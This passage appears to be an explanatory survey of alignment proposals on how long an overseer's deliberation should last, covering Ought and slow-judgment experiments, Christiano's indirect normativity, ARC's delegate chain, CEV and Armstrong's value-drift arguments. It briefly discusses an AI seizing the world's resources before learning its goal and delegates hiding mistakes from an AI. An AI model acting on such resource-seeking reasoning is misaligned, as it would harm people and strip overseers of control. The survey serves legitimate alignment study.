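At depth 2, the method accepted only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. Strict judging tends to reject sound arguments whenever every step has to pass. If judges pass each sound step 85 per cent of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes only 52 per cent of the time (0.85⁴).

The results are also fragile. Judges disagreed widely, and Ought chose how to combine their estimates after seeing the data, separately for each depth. Two other settings reduced the accuracy at depth 2 to 59 and 55 per cent. Ought does not claim to have shown that depth 2 is better than depth 1, the comparison that matters most for whether larger trees help.

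The errors are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The whole review made it clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. In another case, the smaller claims showed that a reviewer was glad a banned film had spread abroad, and judges accepted that he was glad about its political message, when he actually admired its artistic treatment of history. Nothing in the argument was obviously false, but the judges overlooked a missing piece of evidence.

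Ought limited how much text the judges saw, usually to a few hundred characters, but not how long they could spend. The experiment therefore shows what people lose when they lack context, however much time they have. It also tested only whether people could check an argument in parts. Someone who had read the entire review had already found the argument and divided it up, and in a tree of short windows those steps would have to happen within the windows too.

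The questions were at least partly matters of interpretation, which makes them more like questions about values than a programming puzzle is. Some reviews conveyed approval over a whole paragraph, although no single sentence said much about the film's quality. A person's sense of what matters in life may similarly come from many experiences together and be hard to support with any one of them. But the judges had to work out what Ebert meant, not decide what they themselves cared about.

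### The same people after seconds and minutes

Unlike either of those experiments, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) followed how each person's answer changed with time, by asking for three successive answers to each question. In one task, people gave the probability that one quantity was larger than another, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had 15 seconds for their first answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then a further 180. In the other task, they judged whether statements by American politicians were true, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds and access to a search engine.

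In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides on the project, Evans describes an approval-directed agent of the kind Christiano proposed. Slow judgments are expensive to collect, so the researchers asked whether an algorithm could predict them from many quick judgments and a few slow ones.

Evans and colleagues collected 18,577 judgments on quantities and 7,974 on political statements. FHI, the Oxford institute that published the study, reported that people gave better answers when they had more time to think and do research. The improvement was smaller than Evans and colleagues had hoped. Participants often started near 50 per cent and became more confident in one direction, while those who were confident at once were less likely to change their minds. Participants could also stop early, so some "slow" answers took less than 30 seconds.

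The researchers scored predictions by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave, so lower is better. On the quantity questions, always guessing 50 per cent scored 0.138. The best algorithm scored 0.098 when its training data included all the slow judgments. When the researchers removed about 97 per cent of those judgments, the best score was 0.112. Quick judgments were therefore useful, partly because they closely resembled the slow ones. Evans and colleagues concluded that their data made a poor test. Much stronger algorithms have also appeared since 2018.

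The researchers gave one model the correct answer to every question and had it predict that everyone would give that answer with full confidence. It scored 0.216 on the quantity questions, worse than always guessing 50 per cent. Even after several minutes, people were often unsure or mistaken, so an AI that has to predict an overseer's conclusion needs to know more than the correct answer.

Of the three experiments, only this one measures c(t), and it allowed people at most eight minutes per question. A month of full-time work is about 1,200 times as long. Both tasks had factual answers, so more time could bring people closer to the truth without changing what they wanted. The researchers started a third task, nearer to personal judgment, in which scientists rated how useful a paper was for their own research, but too few volunteers took part to give a result.

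### Sub-questions that still need judgment

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar difficulty about AI systems that do safety research. The difficulty concerns hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, the paper's term for tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding whether a large body of experiments shows that a new AI is safe. A common proposal is to split such a task into parts that people can check, then combine the results.

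Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the parts will still require judgment. For instance, someone has to decide how relevant an experiment on a small test model is to a much more capable one, and experts may disagree. Existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each sub-question. Splitting the task can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often this is true of alignment research.

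Their other objection is that the answers are hard to combine. Suppose the physician starts with even odds on whether the heart drug works, and three copies each report evidence that favours it by four to one. If the evidence is independent, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to one, or about 98 per cent. If all three copies relied on the same old trial, the odds are only four to one, or 80 per cent. Each copy has answered her own question correctly, and the top copy goes wrong only if she doesn't know they share a source. With thousands of answers, such connections may be far harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods, including debate between AI systems before a human judge, have no satisfactory way to handle this.

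The paper makes an argument and reports no new experiments, but it suggests how to run some. Researchers could give non-experts a task that experts can judge reliably, or a research problem that someone has already solved, and see whether splitting up the work brings the non-experts closer to the known answer. This would be a fair test of how well the copies read the evidence from the drug trial, because a statistician could check their reading. But no expert knows how much weight the physician would give to an old patient's extra years. The tree's answer could only be compared directly with the one the physician herself would give after the long stretch of thought that the tree is meant to replace.

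## Reflection that lasts years

Some proposals ask the AI to work out where open-ended reflection would lead. This is deliberation by continuing minds with no short limit, lasting years or more. The best-known examples belong to a family of approaches that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

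### A simulated person with unlimited computing power

Christiano's 2012 formalization builds such a definition from two mathematical objects. H describes one person's brain, for example as a model that fits detailed scans of it. T describes a computer with unlimited power. Together they define an imaginary world in which the modelled person sits at the computer, works out what should happen and outputs a number, U. The AI's goal in the real world is to make U as high as possible.

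Only the person inside the definition decides what U is. She can use her computer to simulate the AI and give a high number if she approves of how it behaves. If the medical foundation's physician were that person, she could study medicine and ethics for decades before checking whether the AI had funded the drug trial or the blood test. The AI would do best to fund whichever project it expected her to favour by then.

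Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, he wrote that he did not want to wait for better philosophy. He thought people threatened by a catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding death and leave what philosophy they could to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

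Christiano introduced the idea with an informal example of 100 years of thought. A commenter objected that a person locked in a box for life to answer one obvious moral question might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the unlimited computer makes a big difference. He said the person would probably start by creating a very pleasant place to work and a community made up of copies of herself, copies of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. Another commenter thought this was too much for one person, who would have to organise a society and keep everyone's values intact, including her own.

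The 100 years were not a limit. Christiano was willing to let the computer stop any single calculation that would run for more than, say, a million years, so that a typing mistake could not freeze it forever. But he ultimately wanted the person to be able to run calculations of any length, which rules out a fixed maximum number of steps. In a later exchange, he said the reflection should continue "long enough that we expect it to have converged adequately". If c(t) is the overseer's answer after time t, the designers have to choose a length beyond which they expect c(t) to change very little, without having seen c(t).

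*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay that describes the simulated reflection as lasting centuries, criticizes this choice. It argues that the proposal replaces the question "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?" People have thought about the first question for thousands of years, but nobody has useful intuitions about the second. The essay accepts that the simulated person's moral views might eventually settle, in which case the exact length would matter little.

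Even then, the views she settled on could depend on how the designers modelled her. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which seems a good reason to leave it out of the model. But knowing what hunger feels like helps people sympathise with others who suffer. The essay's author expects the final answer to depend strongly on many such decisions, especially when the model runs for hundreds of simulated years.

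### Whether an AI could predict the answer

The same essay compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to count. U is harder to estimate, because mathematicians have a theorem that closely approximates the number of primes but none for what a person would conclude after centuries of thought.

Christiano answered that the AI needs only reasonable beliefs about U. People can already tell that the modelled person would object to torture, so an AI that reasons as well as people do could tell this too. A commenter replied with a thought experiment that replaces the brain scans in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the scans but nobody can feasibly turn back into them. The definition of H then begins with a search for the scans that match the code. The definition still picks out the same person, and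 she still objects to torture, but the AI cannot discover this from the definition alone. People's ability to foresee part of the answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI can.

A defender of the proposal suggested that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. This is easier to imagine now than in 2012, because language models learn much about human reactions from text. This approach should help with easy verdicts, such as the one on torture, but it helps much less with how the physician, after a century of study, would weigh a year of an old patient's life, since nobody she could ask knows that either.

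Another researcher doubted that an AI could handle such a goal. The simulation would take far too much computing power to run, and the AI would have to treat it as an arbitrary program, with no known structure to make its output easier to predict. Christiano agreed that no known technique could build an AI with a goal defined so abstractly. By then he had come to prefer having the overseer evaluate the AI's actions directly.

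Commenters also worried about what the AI would do before it had a good idea of what U rewards. It might see that more computers would help it find out, and take over the world's resources to get them, destroying things people care about before it had learned that they mattered. One participant thought that an AI able to see the benefits of taking over would probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. He was more worried that, with a realistic amount of computing power, it would do nothing at all.

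### Handing judgment to tomorrow's self

Christiano returned to the problem with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Most of the report is about how to make an AI truthfully answer questions about what it knows, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault when someone may have tampered with the cameras. In an appendix, they assume this problem is solved for simple questions and consider how people could then use the answers to guide a powerful AI.

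The procedure starts with the next 24 hours. The AI considers many possible futures, and the overseer asks it what happens to her in each one. If she is hungry tomorrow in one future because the AI locked a door, and well fed in another, she will probably prefer the second. She chooses the person whose decisions she would trust most instead of trying to work out the long-term consequences herself. That person is usually a version of herself from tomorrow, but she can choose someone else if she expects to die or thinks that person would decide more wisely.

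Call the person she chooses H₁. The AI predicts whom H₁ would choose in the same way, which gives H₂, then whom H₂ would choose, and so on:

overseer → H₁ → H₂ → H₃ → … → H_limit

The overseer may lack the concepts to judge, for example, whether an alien form of life matters morally. But if she trusts tomorrow's self, who trusts the next day's, and so on, she can defer to a later self who has learned them. After a long time, this chain reaches a final delegate, H_limit, and the AI takes the action it predicts H_limit would like best.

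Each judgment concerns only a day, but the reflection can last as long as the chain does. A ten-year chain of daily links has about 3,650 delegates. If each delegate is the previous one a day later, with her memories intact, the reflection continues for ten years without a break. HCH also uses short steps, but it starts each one with a fresh copy of the overseer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set no length for the chain beyond "a long time", and expect that people in it could build new tools and change over many generations.

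### Why Christiano changed the proposal

Christiano explained the change in an exchange with Wei Dai. His 2012 definition was precise, in that a long enough computation would produce the answer, but Dai had pointed out at the time that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about the definition. Christiano also worried that an imaginary person in a world quite unlike ours might reach different conclusions from real people, or bad ones. The newer version relies on predictions about people who live in the real world with an AI to protect them, and he thought an AI would find these predictions easier.

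Even so, Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't expect the AI to predict people in the distant future in any detail. It would mainly have to keep them safe and acquire money and other flexible resources for them. Once they had decided what was good, it would use the resources as they wished. A hostile AI would have to plan how to gain resources for later copies of itself, so an equally capable friendly AI should be able to do the same for people. Meanwhile, the friendly AI would look after people's basic needs according to their present moral views.

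This makes prediction much easier, but only for decisions that can wait. The foundation's AI can know that the physician will want to be alive and want the foundation to have money without knowing what she will think in 20 years. But it can't decide from that alone whether to fund the drug trial or the blood test this month. The plan also assumes that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while gaining resources that other AIs may be competing for.

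### Errors along the chain

Small mistakes at each link could eventually send the chain somewhere bad. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider this risk essentially inevitable, because people already depend on each day's choices to shape who they are the next day. They claim only that the question of whether the chain will lead somewhere good is much the same as it would be without AI.

Small daily risks do add up, though. If each daily link had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error that nobody could undo, the chance of at least one such error would be about 31 per cent after ten years and 97 per cent after a century.

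Some errors would not show up within a day. In one of the report's examples, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement. Someone watches it and, five years later, decides to devote their life to making paperclips. They see nothing wrong with the way they reached this decision, and neither would anyone checking their life a day at a time.

The suggested defence compares many possible versions of the same person, each shown a different advertisement. Beforehand, the person would have no strong preference about which one to see. If almost every other version thinks the paperclip plan is bad, the AI should distrust the one who likes it, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked. But this comparison can go wrong when good judgment depends on unusual conditions. If most mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, those who breathed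 normal air would be the exceptions, and the comparison would favour the mad majority. The AI would have to reason separately about which conditions people need to think well.

### Dai's objections to the chain

Dai pointed out that the chain might lead to people the AI cannot predict. Each delegate chooses from the futures the AI is considering, and over many links these choices could lead to a strange and very unlikely future. An AI that wants power needs to understand only the likely futures, so it might never learn to predict the people in this one. Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist, partly because very alien ones would be hard to predict. This similarity also limits how far the reflection can move from ordinary life.

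Dai also asked how H_limit could have an opinion about what the AI should do today while busy with a life of their own. The AI could imagine a copy of H_limit, put it in a virtual room and explain the present situation. But the copy would know it was in an artificial world, which Christiano had hoped to avoid.

Christiano answered that, ideally, each delegate would only have to say what they wanted for their own future. If the AI predicted that it would gain too few resources to give H_limit what they wanted, it would consider a different action now. H_limit would not need to know about any of this.

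He did not think the strong form of this answer would work. A wiser delegate might realise that an early decision had been a mistake, but saying so could lead the AI to choose a different future, in which that delegate would never exist. A delegate who cared about their own life might keep quiet, so the people best placed to notice the most important mistakes could also have the strongest reason to hide them.

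### The case for years

Supporters of long reflection can point out that some subjects take years to learn, and that nobody has shown that short periods of deliberation can replace those years. Self-knowledge can also come slowly. Someone may feel passionately about a cause mainly because they want to impress a friend, and realise this only long after the two have lost touch.

They can also argue that a person who keeps thinking has more chances to find her early mistakes. Whether this is enough depends on how often she finds old mistakes compared with how often she makes new ones. Suppose on any day a person with a sound view of some question has a one-in-10,000 chance of adopting a mistaken one, and a person with a mistaken view has a one-in-1,000 chance of correcting it. The table gives the chance that she is mistaken when she stops deliberating.

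| Length of reflection | If she starts with a mistaken view | If she starts with a sound view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97% | 0.3% |
| 1 year | 70% | 3% |
| 10 years | 11% | 9% |
| 100 years | 9% | 9% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why someone might want years rather than months. A month hardly helps a person who starts with a mistaken view, while ten years probably corrects it, and more time adds little. The result depends heavily on how easy mistakes are to notice. If the daily chance of correcting one is only one in 100,000, a person who starts with a sound view has an 89 per cent chance of being mistaken after a century.

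*Humans Reflecting on HRH* describes a process designed to get better at finding its own mistakes. In each round, a person receives the previous round's values, along with information about the world. They deliberate for a while, then pass improved values and an improved method of reflection to the next round. The post claims that, apart from constant factors, this is the best reflection people can achieve, because if someone could think of a better method, the person in the process could too, and the next round would use it.

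This argument assumes that the person can still recognise a better method when they find one. A bad round might produce a method that makes its own faults harder to see. The post's author acknowledges that the process might not converge on human values and that nobody knows how to build it. In the comments, the author also worried that it might swing back and forth forever. A commenter thought that reflection would probably never finish, so an AI would always have to work from an imperfect prediction of the result.

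Another argument for letting the deliberation last years is that stopping early also commits the overseer to a view. An AI that acts on the physician's opinion after one day treats that opinion as good enough, just as a longer process treats her opinion after ten years. This matters most for irreversible decisions. If the physician changes her mind next year, the foundation can change how it weighs old and middle-aged patients, but it cannot undo a choice that permanently fixes what future people can do.

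### Whether long reflection brings people together

If people who start with different views would eventually agree, it would matter less whom the AI followed and exactly how long the reflection lasted. In a 2025 discussion with another AI researcher, a commenter guessed that after a day's reflection on different ways the world might go, the researcher's moral judgments would be closer to those of Claude 4 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, than to those of most people. After something more like a long reflection, the commenter hoped that most people would end up quite close to one another, and closer to the researcher than to the model, but gave this a probability of only 0.7.

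The hope assumes that people share most of the basic reactions they use to judge whether something is good or bad. The commenter saw two reasons it might fail. People's basic reactions may differ more than they seem to, and not only in extreme cases such as psychopaths. Early choices could also have lasting effects, especially choices about how to reflect and how much to trust those reactions. Two people who began by choosing different teachers might disagree more every year.

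The 0.7 is one person's guess, and no experiment comes close to testing it, because the studies of how people's answers change with time cover only minutes. Even if the guess is right, agreement among people after very long reflection doesn't show that the result still represents who they were when they began. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has raised this objection about reflection lasting ten thousand years.

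### Reflection by whole societies

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill use the phrase "long reflection" for an actual period of deliberation. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible. People would argue with one another and pass on what they learned to their children. The reflection could take place without an AI predicting its outcome, but its conclusions would come far too late for a foundation choosing between two grants this month.

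Such a long period of reflection would need a very stable world. A serious objection to a plan that requires centuries of waiting is that anyone powerful enough to keep the world stable for that long could already shortcut most of the reflection, perhaps with AI that could do the same intellectual work much faster. However, someone who can prevent wars can't necessarily build an AI that reasons well about ethics, and people would still have to judge the AI's conclusions. They may also want to take part in the debate rather than just receive its result.

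A contributor to *How is ARC planning to use ELK* wanted people to decide when and how AI should enter moral deliberation, rather than have to involve it to stay competitive. The contributor was open to using AI as a tool in that deliberation, but every proposal they had seen for replacing normal moral debate seemed really bad to them.

A June 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more favourable to letting AIs decide. It argues that people should aim for a future in which they hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs, and that the main danger is choosing the wrong kind of AI. AIs could roughly mirror human values, perhaps with small changes to remove inconsistencies, or they could think deeply and carefully about philosophy for themselves.

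A philosophical AI might work through years of moral argument without predicting what any particular person would think. That would avoid having to simulate the physician for a century, but the result would be the AI's own considered judgment. The foundation would still need reason to believe that she would have reached the same conclusion, or that she would be right to accept the AI's conclusion if hers would have been different.

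## How long reflection can depart from the person served

The foundation could also have reason to doubt the physician's own conclusions if she reached them through a very long reflection. After fifty imagined years, she might be almost as much a stranger to her present self as a philosophical AI would be.

### Changes that count as value drift

Many changes of mind are not value drift, because the person who began reflecting would accept them as corrections. If the physician turns against the drug trial because she learns that an earlier one failed, she still wants to help patients and has only changed her view of how to do it. She may also discover that her wishes conflict. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays for each swap. Someone who saw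 that they were paying to end up with the holiday they started with would probably settle on an order.

Some changes alter what a person wants in a way she would welcome. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes she wants this out of kindness. If she could see a printout of her emotions, she would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and would change her mind.

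In a harder case, the AI also manages the physician's savings. Her father needs care at home, and today she would pay for it even if the same money could save several strangers. After fifty imagined years of reflection, she no longer thinks relatives have any special claim on her, and she would give the money to the strangers. If the AI acted on this conclusion, it would harm her father, who needs the care now.

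Whether this is value drift depends on how she got there. She may have been ashamed of her loyalty all along and hoped to outgrow it. She may have noticed that she condemns officials who favour their relatives, and dropped her own loyalty to be consistent. Or she may have spent fifty years in an imagined study without seeing her family, until her loyalty faded. That last case is drift, even though by then she could probably give good reasons for her new view. An AI that looks only at her final view cannot tell which of these happened.

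Even an appeal to consistency can let her views drift, because consistency requires her to give something up but does not determine what. She could have decided instead that officials must be impartial but daughters need not be.

The definition of value drift also doesn't specify how much explanation the person at the start receives. If the AI told the physician only the conclusion, she would reject it. She might still reject it after an afternoon of argument, but accept it after five years of moral philosophy. However, those five years might have changed her values, in which case her agreement proves little.

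### Distance from the present person

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He calls the gap between such a wish and the present person "distance". It depends on how hard the wish would be to explain to her and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained the wish. At a medium distance, she would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, she could not understand it at all.

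In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated wish is to leave Steve alive, and calls this a medium distance. He suspects that we would call it short if people routinely edited their own minds. Distance therefore depends on what people are used to as well as on how much thinking separates the present person from the extrapolated one.

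Yudkowsky would let people act on a friend's hypothetical wishes only when those are close to the friend's present ones, because people are bad at predicting one another's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands. An AI may go further, but it should trust a hypothetical self less the more that self differs from the present person, and its trust should fall faster for instructions to do something than for warnings against it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

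Under this rule, the physician's fifty-year self could block an irreversible decision but could not send the money for her father's care to strangers. The reflection could be as long as anyone liked, because the rule limits only its authority. The rule works less well when doing nothing also does harm. If a distant self warned against the heart drug trial for reasons nobody understood, and the AI obeyed, patients might die for lack of the drug.

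### Ten thousand years of morality or ten weeks of mathematics

Armstrong first objected to reflection lasting ten thousand years in reply to people who argued that building a safe AI would take a great deal of thinking anyway, so they might as well leave it to an algorithmic version of themselves. He answered that thinking to solve a specific problem is different from thinking that changes one's values. An AI that did whatever a copy of him would do after thinking about morality for ten thousand years seemed to him to invite value drift. He thought it much safer to have ten copies of himself work on ten theorems for a week each and return a proof or a counterexample.

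If each copy takes one theorem, the total labour is ten weeks and the unbroken stretch is one week, compared with about 520,000 weeks for the moral thinker. The theorem plan also differs in that it produces only proofs, which a mathematician can check. Armstrong suggested judging such plans by the nature of the problem and the amount of information that comes out, as well as by the length of thought. By that standard, a copy of the physician who spends a month on what she owes her father may be more likely to drift than one who spends a year on a theorem.

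Wei Dai asked why anyone had to solve the problem of drift in advance, since the imagined person could spend the first few years working out how to prevent it during the rest. He was more worried that someone who thought alone for even a few years would probably go mad. So the designers would need to imagine a group and choose its members, its rules and its way of settling disagreements. With bad rules, the group might fall apart before it could improve them.

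Armstrong replied that over the previous few years he had found problems with such plans that others had not expected. He thought the deliberation would have failed if one of those people had gone into it at that time. He would not trust many others to do it and barely trusted himself. He also expected to fail if he tried to preserve his own values with only the resources inside a simulation, though he thought the right social arrangements might work.

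He compared the plan to locking AI safety researchers in a house without the internet for ten years to see what they came up with. Everyone would notice the flaws, he said, but people relax when they hear that the house is a simulation. A simulation could be more alienating than the house, since its occupants would know that someone could manipulate their emotions or their tiredness. Real researchers have rival institutions, outside criticism and contact with the surrounding culture. Armstrong thought a simulation could work if psychologists and anthropologists helped plan it. Dai agreed that the social side was probably the hardest part, but expected real life to soon become so strange that a well-made virtual environment might cause less drift.

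One participant suggested a research team of at least 30 people, and ideally a few hundred, who would live with friends and family in a virtual town for about five years. The participant thought that a period that was long compared with a human lifespan would be dangerous.

Another participant doubted that less thinking was safer, since stopping early also commits the overseer to a view. They proposed running many copies with slightly different starting conditions, for periods between one week and ten thousand years. Before seeing the answers, the overseer would learn only how closely they agreed, and close agreement would give her more reason to trust them. This test, like voting in a tree of short windows, would miss anything that pushed every copy in the same direction.

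Another participant feared that values could harden in the wrong position. Some people form their values in youth and by old age hold them as a rigid system that experience no longer changes. Brain ageing explains part of this, but the participant thought that repeating the same thoughts also contributes, and reported thinking of the same number at the start of every meal. An imagined physician whose brain never aged could still fall into such habits over ten thousand years.

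In hardening, she still cares about the same things but loses the ability to accept corrections that she would have welcomed at the start. This differs from value drift, in which what she cares about changes. Safeguards that stop her from changing would therefore protect her against drift but make hardening more likely.

### From kindness to the destruction of all life

Drift can also happen through changes that each look like an improvement. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, describes a series of future selves, each of whom revises the values of the one before:

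1. Armstrong wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. His next self becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. He sees no reason to rank humans above animals, and values all sentient creatures equally.
4. He finds sentience too vague a boundary, and extends his altruism to all living things.
5. Viruses make the boundary of life look vague too, so he values everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
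6. He decides that anything may be beautiful to the right observer, and values everything.
7. He sees that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he sets out to end all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Armstrong claims only that something like this could happen. He wants his initial values to take priority over later ones whenever the two conflict greatly. He gives the seventh self no credit for having developed from him, since torture could also bring him to accept any values.

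The story gives no dates, so the seven revisions might take seven centuries, or one week for someone who thinks about little else. A longer reflection allows more time for such changes, but they could also happen in a short one.

Several readers thought that a more intelligent Armstrong would catch the errors, such as the circularity of deciding to value everything worthwhile. The commenter Lukas Gloor made a more serious objection. He imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to support rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. If initial values always won large conflicts, that man would keep his prejudices forever. Gloor thought that the seventh self is absurd because of the bad reasoning at each step, and that the first self has no right to reject a conclusion before he has followed the arguments for it.

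In a joking reply to the story, Yudkowsky imagines showing it to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. One reader chose the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anyone's values. Another chose the last step, because the earlier ones at least had reasons behind them.

One commenter suggested that the AI should make a change only if the present person approves of everything it would lead to. He saw that a committed racist would then never improve, so as a compromise he would allow two or three revisions at first and let the resulting self raise or lower the limit. This limit counts changes of values instead of years, so the physician could study heart failure for decades without reaching it. However, someone would have to define what counts as a single revision, and one large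 revision could do more damage than seven small ones.

Armstrong also wanted to know how many endpoints the process has. If ten trillion moral starting points led to only a thousand endpoints, the result would depend more on the process than on the person, and he would consider the process flawed. This is a problem for the test that compares the answers of many copies, because a flawed process could make the copies agree. Another commenter replied that even a good process may have far fewer satisfactory endpoints than starting points.

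### What the starting person loses

Armstrong later suggested a way to put a number on the gap between two sets of values. He did so in a discussion of his essay *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, which argues that the condition that ends a reflection can shape the result more than the starting point does. Let U and V be utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how good it is by someone's values. Let E_V(U) be how well things are expected to go by the standards of U when an agent that maximises V is in charge. The distance from U to V is

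d(U,V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U).

In words, it is what someone with values U loses when an agent that maximises V replaces one that maximises U.

In the earlier example of the physician's savings, U now stands for her values at the start, V for her values after 25 years of reflection, and W for her values after 50. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for three ways to use the money.

| Use of the money | At the start (U) | After 25 years (V) | After 50 years (W) |
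|---|---|---|---|
| All on her father's care | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Half on each | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| All to strangers | 0 | 9 | 10 |

At the start, she would spend everything on her father. After 25 years she would split the money, which by her original standards is a loss of 10 − 9 = 1. After another 25 years she would give it all to strangers, which by her standards at the halfway point is also a loss of 10 − 9 = 1. But by her original standards, giving it all to strangers is a loss of 10 − 0 = 10, so d(U,W) is 10. With ordinary distances, two steps of 1 can't take anyone further than 2. Armstrong's measure doesn't follow this rule, so limiting the size of each step does not limit the total. The same is true of the chain of daily delegates that Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed, in which each delegate has to satisfy only the one before.

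The measure is also asymmetric. By the standards of her fifty-year self, she would lose only d(W,U) = 10 − 8 = 2 by going back to the original plan. If the AI asked this later self how far she had moved, she would say not far, although by her original standards she had lost everything that mattered. An AI that serves the person at the start must therefore measure the loss by U. The losses of 10 and 2 are comparable only if a point means the same on both scales, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

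One commenter had objected that values can change greatly without harm. He would not mind if his descendants cared nothing for literature or democracy, provided they were happy and suffered little. Armstrong's measure allows for this, since it counts only losses that matter under U. Another commenter pointed out that the choice a person's values favor depends on what each option costs. If an insurer paid for the father's care, the physician might give her savings to strangers both at the start and after fifty years. The distance would then be zero, even though her values had changed as much as before.

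Armstrong acknowledges that people do not really have utility functions, but he still wants to penalise a reflection for moving too far from where it began. This penalty would restrain the seventh self in Armstrong's story. It would also restrain Gloor's eighteenth-century man, because it measures every loss by his starting values, including his prejudices.

### Whether the endpoint has authority over the start

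Even if a reflection avoided every mistake the physician can think of, she could still ask why its conclusion should bind her now. One answer is that what is valuable for a person just is whatever an idealised version of her would value. Carlsmith, who has been drawn to this view, tests it by imagining a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill a world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in intricate patterns, for reasons Carlsmith cannot follow. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, but his ideal self tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

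Carlsmith would agree with the result of the reflection if he went through the same process. However, brainwashing can also make its victims agree with it, so something other than agreement has to separate good reflection from bad. Full information is not enough, because a fully informed person still has to choose between conflicting wishes, and her choice may depend on the order in which she learned things. She could use the method of reflection she now prefers, but her present preferences about methods may conflict or be mistaken. If she uses the method her ideal self would prefer, she first has to know which self is ideal, so the argument is circular.

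Carlsmith still finds imagined selves useful. If hardly any of the idealised selves he finds plausible would support a plan, he would consider it a mistake. But he regards them as advisers whom he may follow or ignore, and he trusts them less as they become harder to understand.

An AI can't easily treat imagined selves this way, because it is supposed to act without consulting the real person each time. The physician would have to decide in advance which self it should follow on which questions. Gloor's reply to Carlsmith suggests how she might choose. Gloor objected to the view that a person loses nothing by deferring to long reflection. On that view, if different methods of reflection agree, the person gains by following them, and if they disagree, no result is better than any other. Gloor argued that this holds only for people whose values are still unsettled, because someone with firm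 convictions can lose them.

The physician might therefore allow decades of reflection on how to weigh the old against the middle-aged, because she is unsure about it, and only a few days on whether to look after her father, since she is already sure of her answer. This seems better than setting one length for every question. Its weakness is that people can be sure of things they would be better off doubting, as the eighteenth-century man was.

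Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a conflict between an earlier and a later self. A young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and to regard the man who asks as a "corrupted later self". She agrees, and in time his ideals fade.

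The young man has declared in advance that any such change is value drift. But his promise also covers changes he might have accepted. If he learned that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year, he might well want to help them in another way. To stay loyal to the young man, his wife has to know why his older self changed his mind, just as the AI has to know why the physician stopped caring for her father.

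The older Russian is a real person who can complain that his wife is ignoring him. The physician's fifty-year self exists only in the AI's prediction, so the AI breaks no promise to that self by disregarding its opinion. That opinion has authority only if the real physician gave it authority.

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) discusses a view on which personal identity is a less deep fact than we tend to think and can hold to a reduced degree. On this view, the later physician's authority to speak for the earlier one could weaken gradually as the connection between them did, rather than end in a particular year. Yudkowsky's rule similarly reduces the influence of distant selves.

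### How much real people change

Psychologists have studied how values change over part of an ordinary life. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* describes the leading theory, by Shalom Schwartz, which treats values as broad goals that guide people in many kinds of situation and arranges ten basic values in four groups. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* cites a review by Schwartz which found that older people tend to give more weight to tradition, security and the welfare of others, and less to novelty and personal success.

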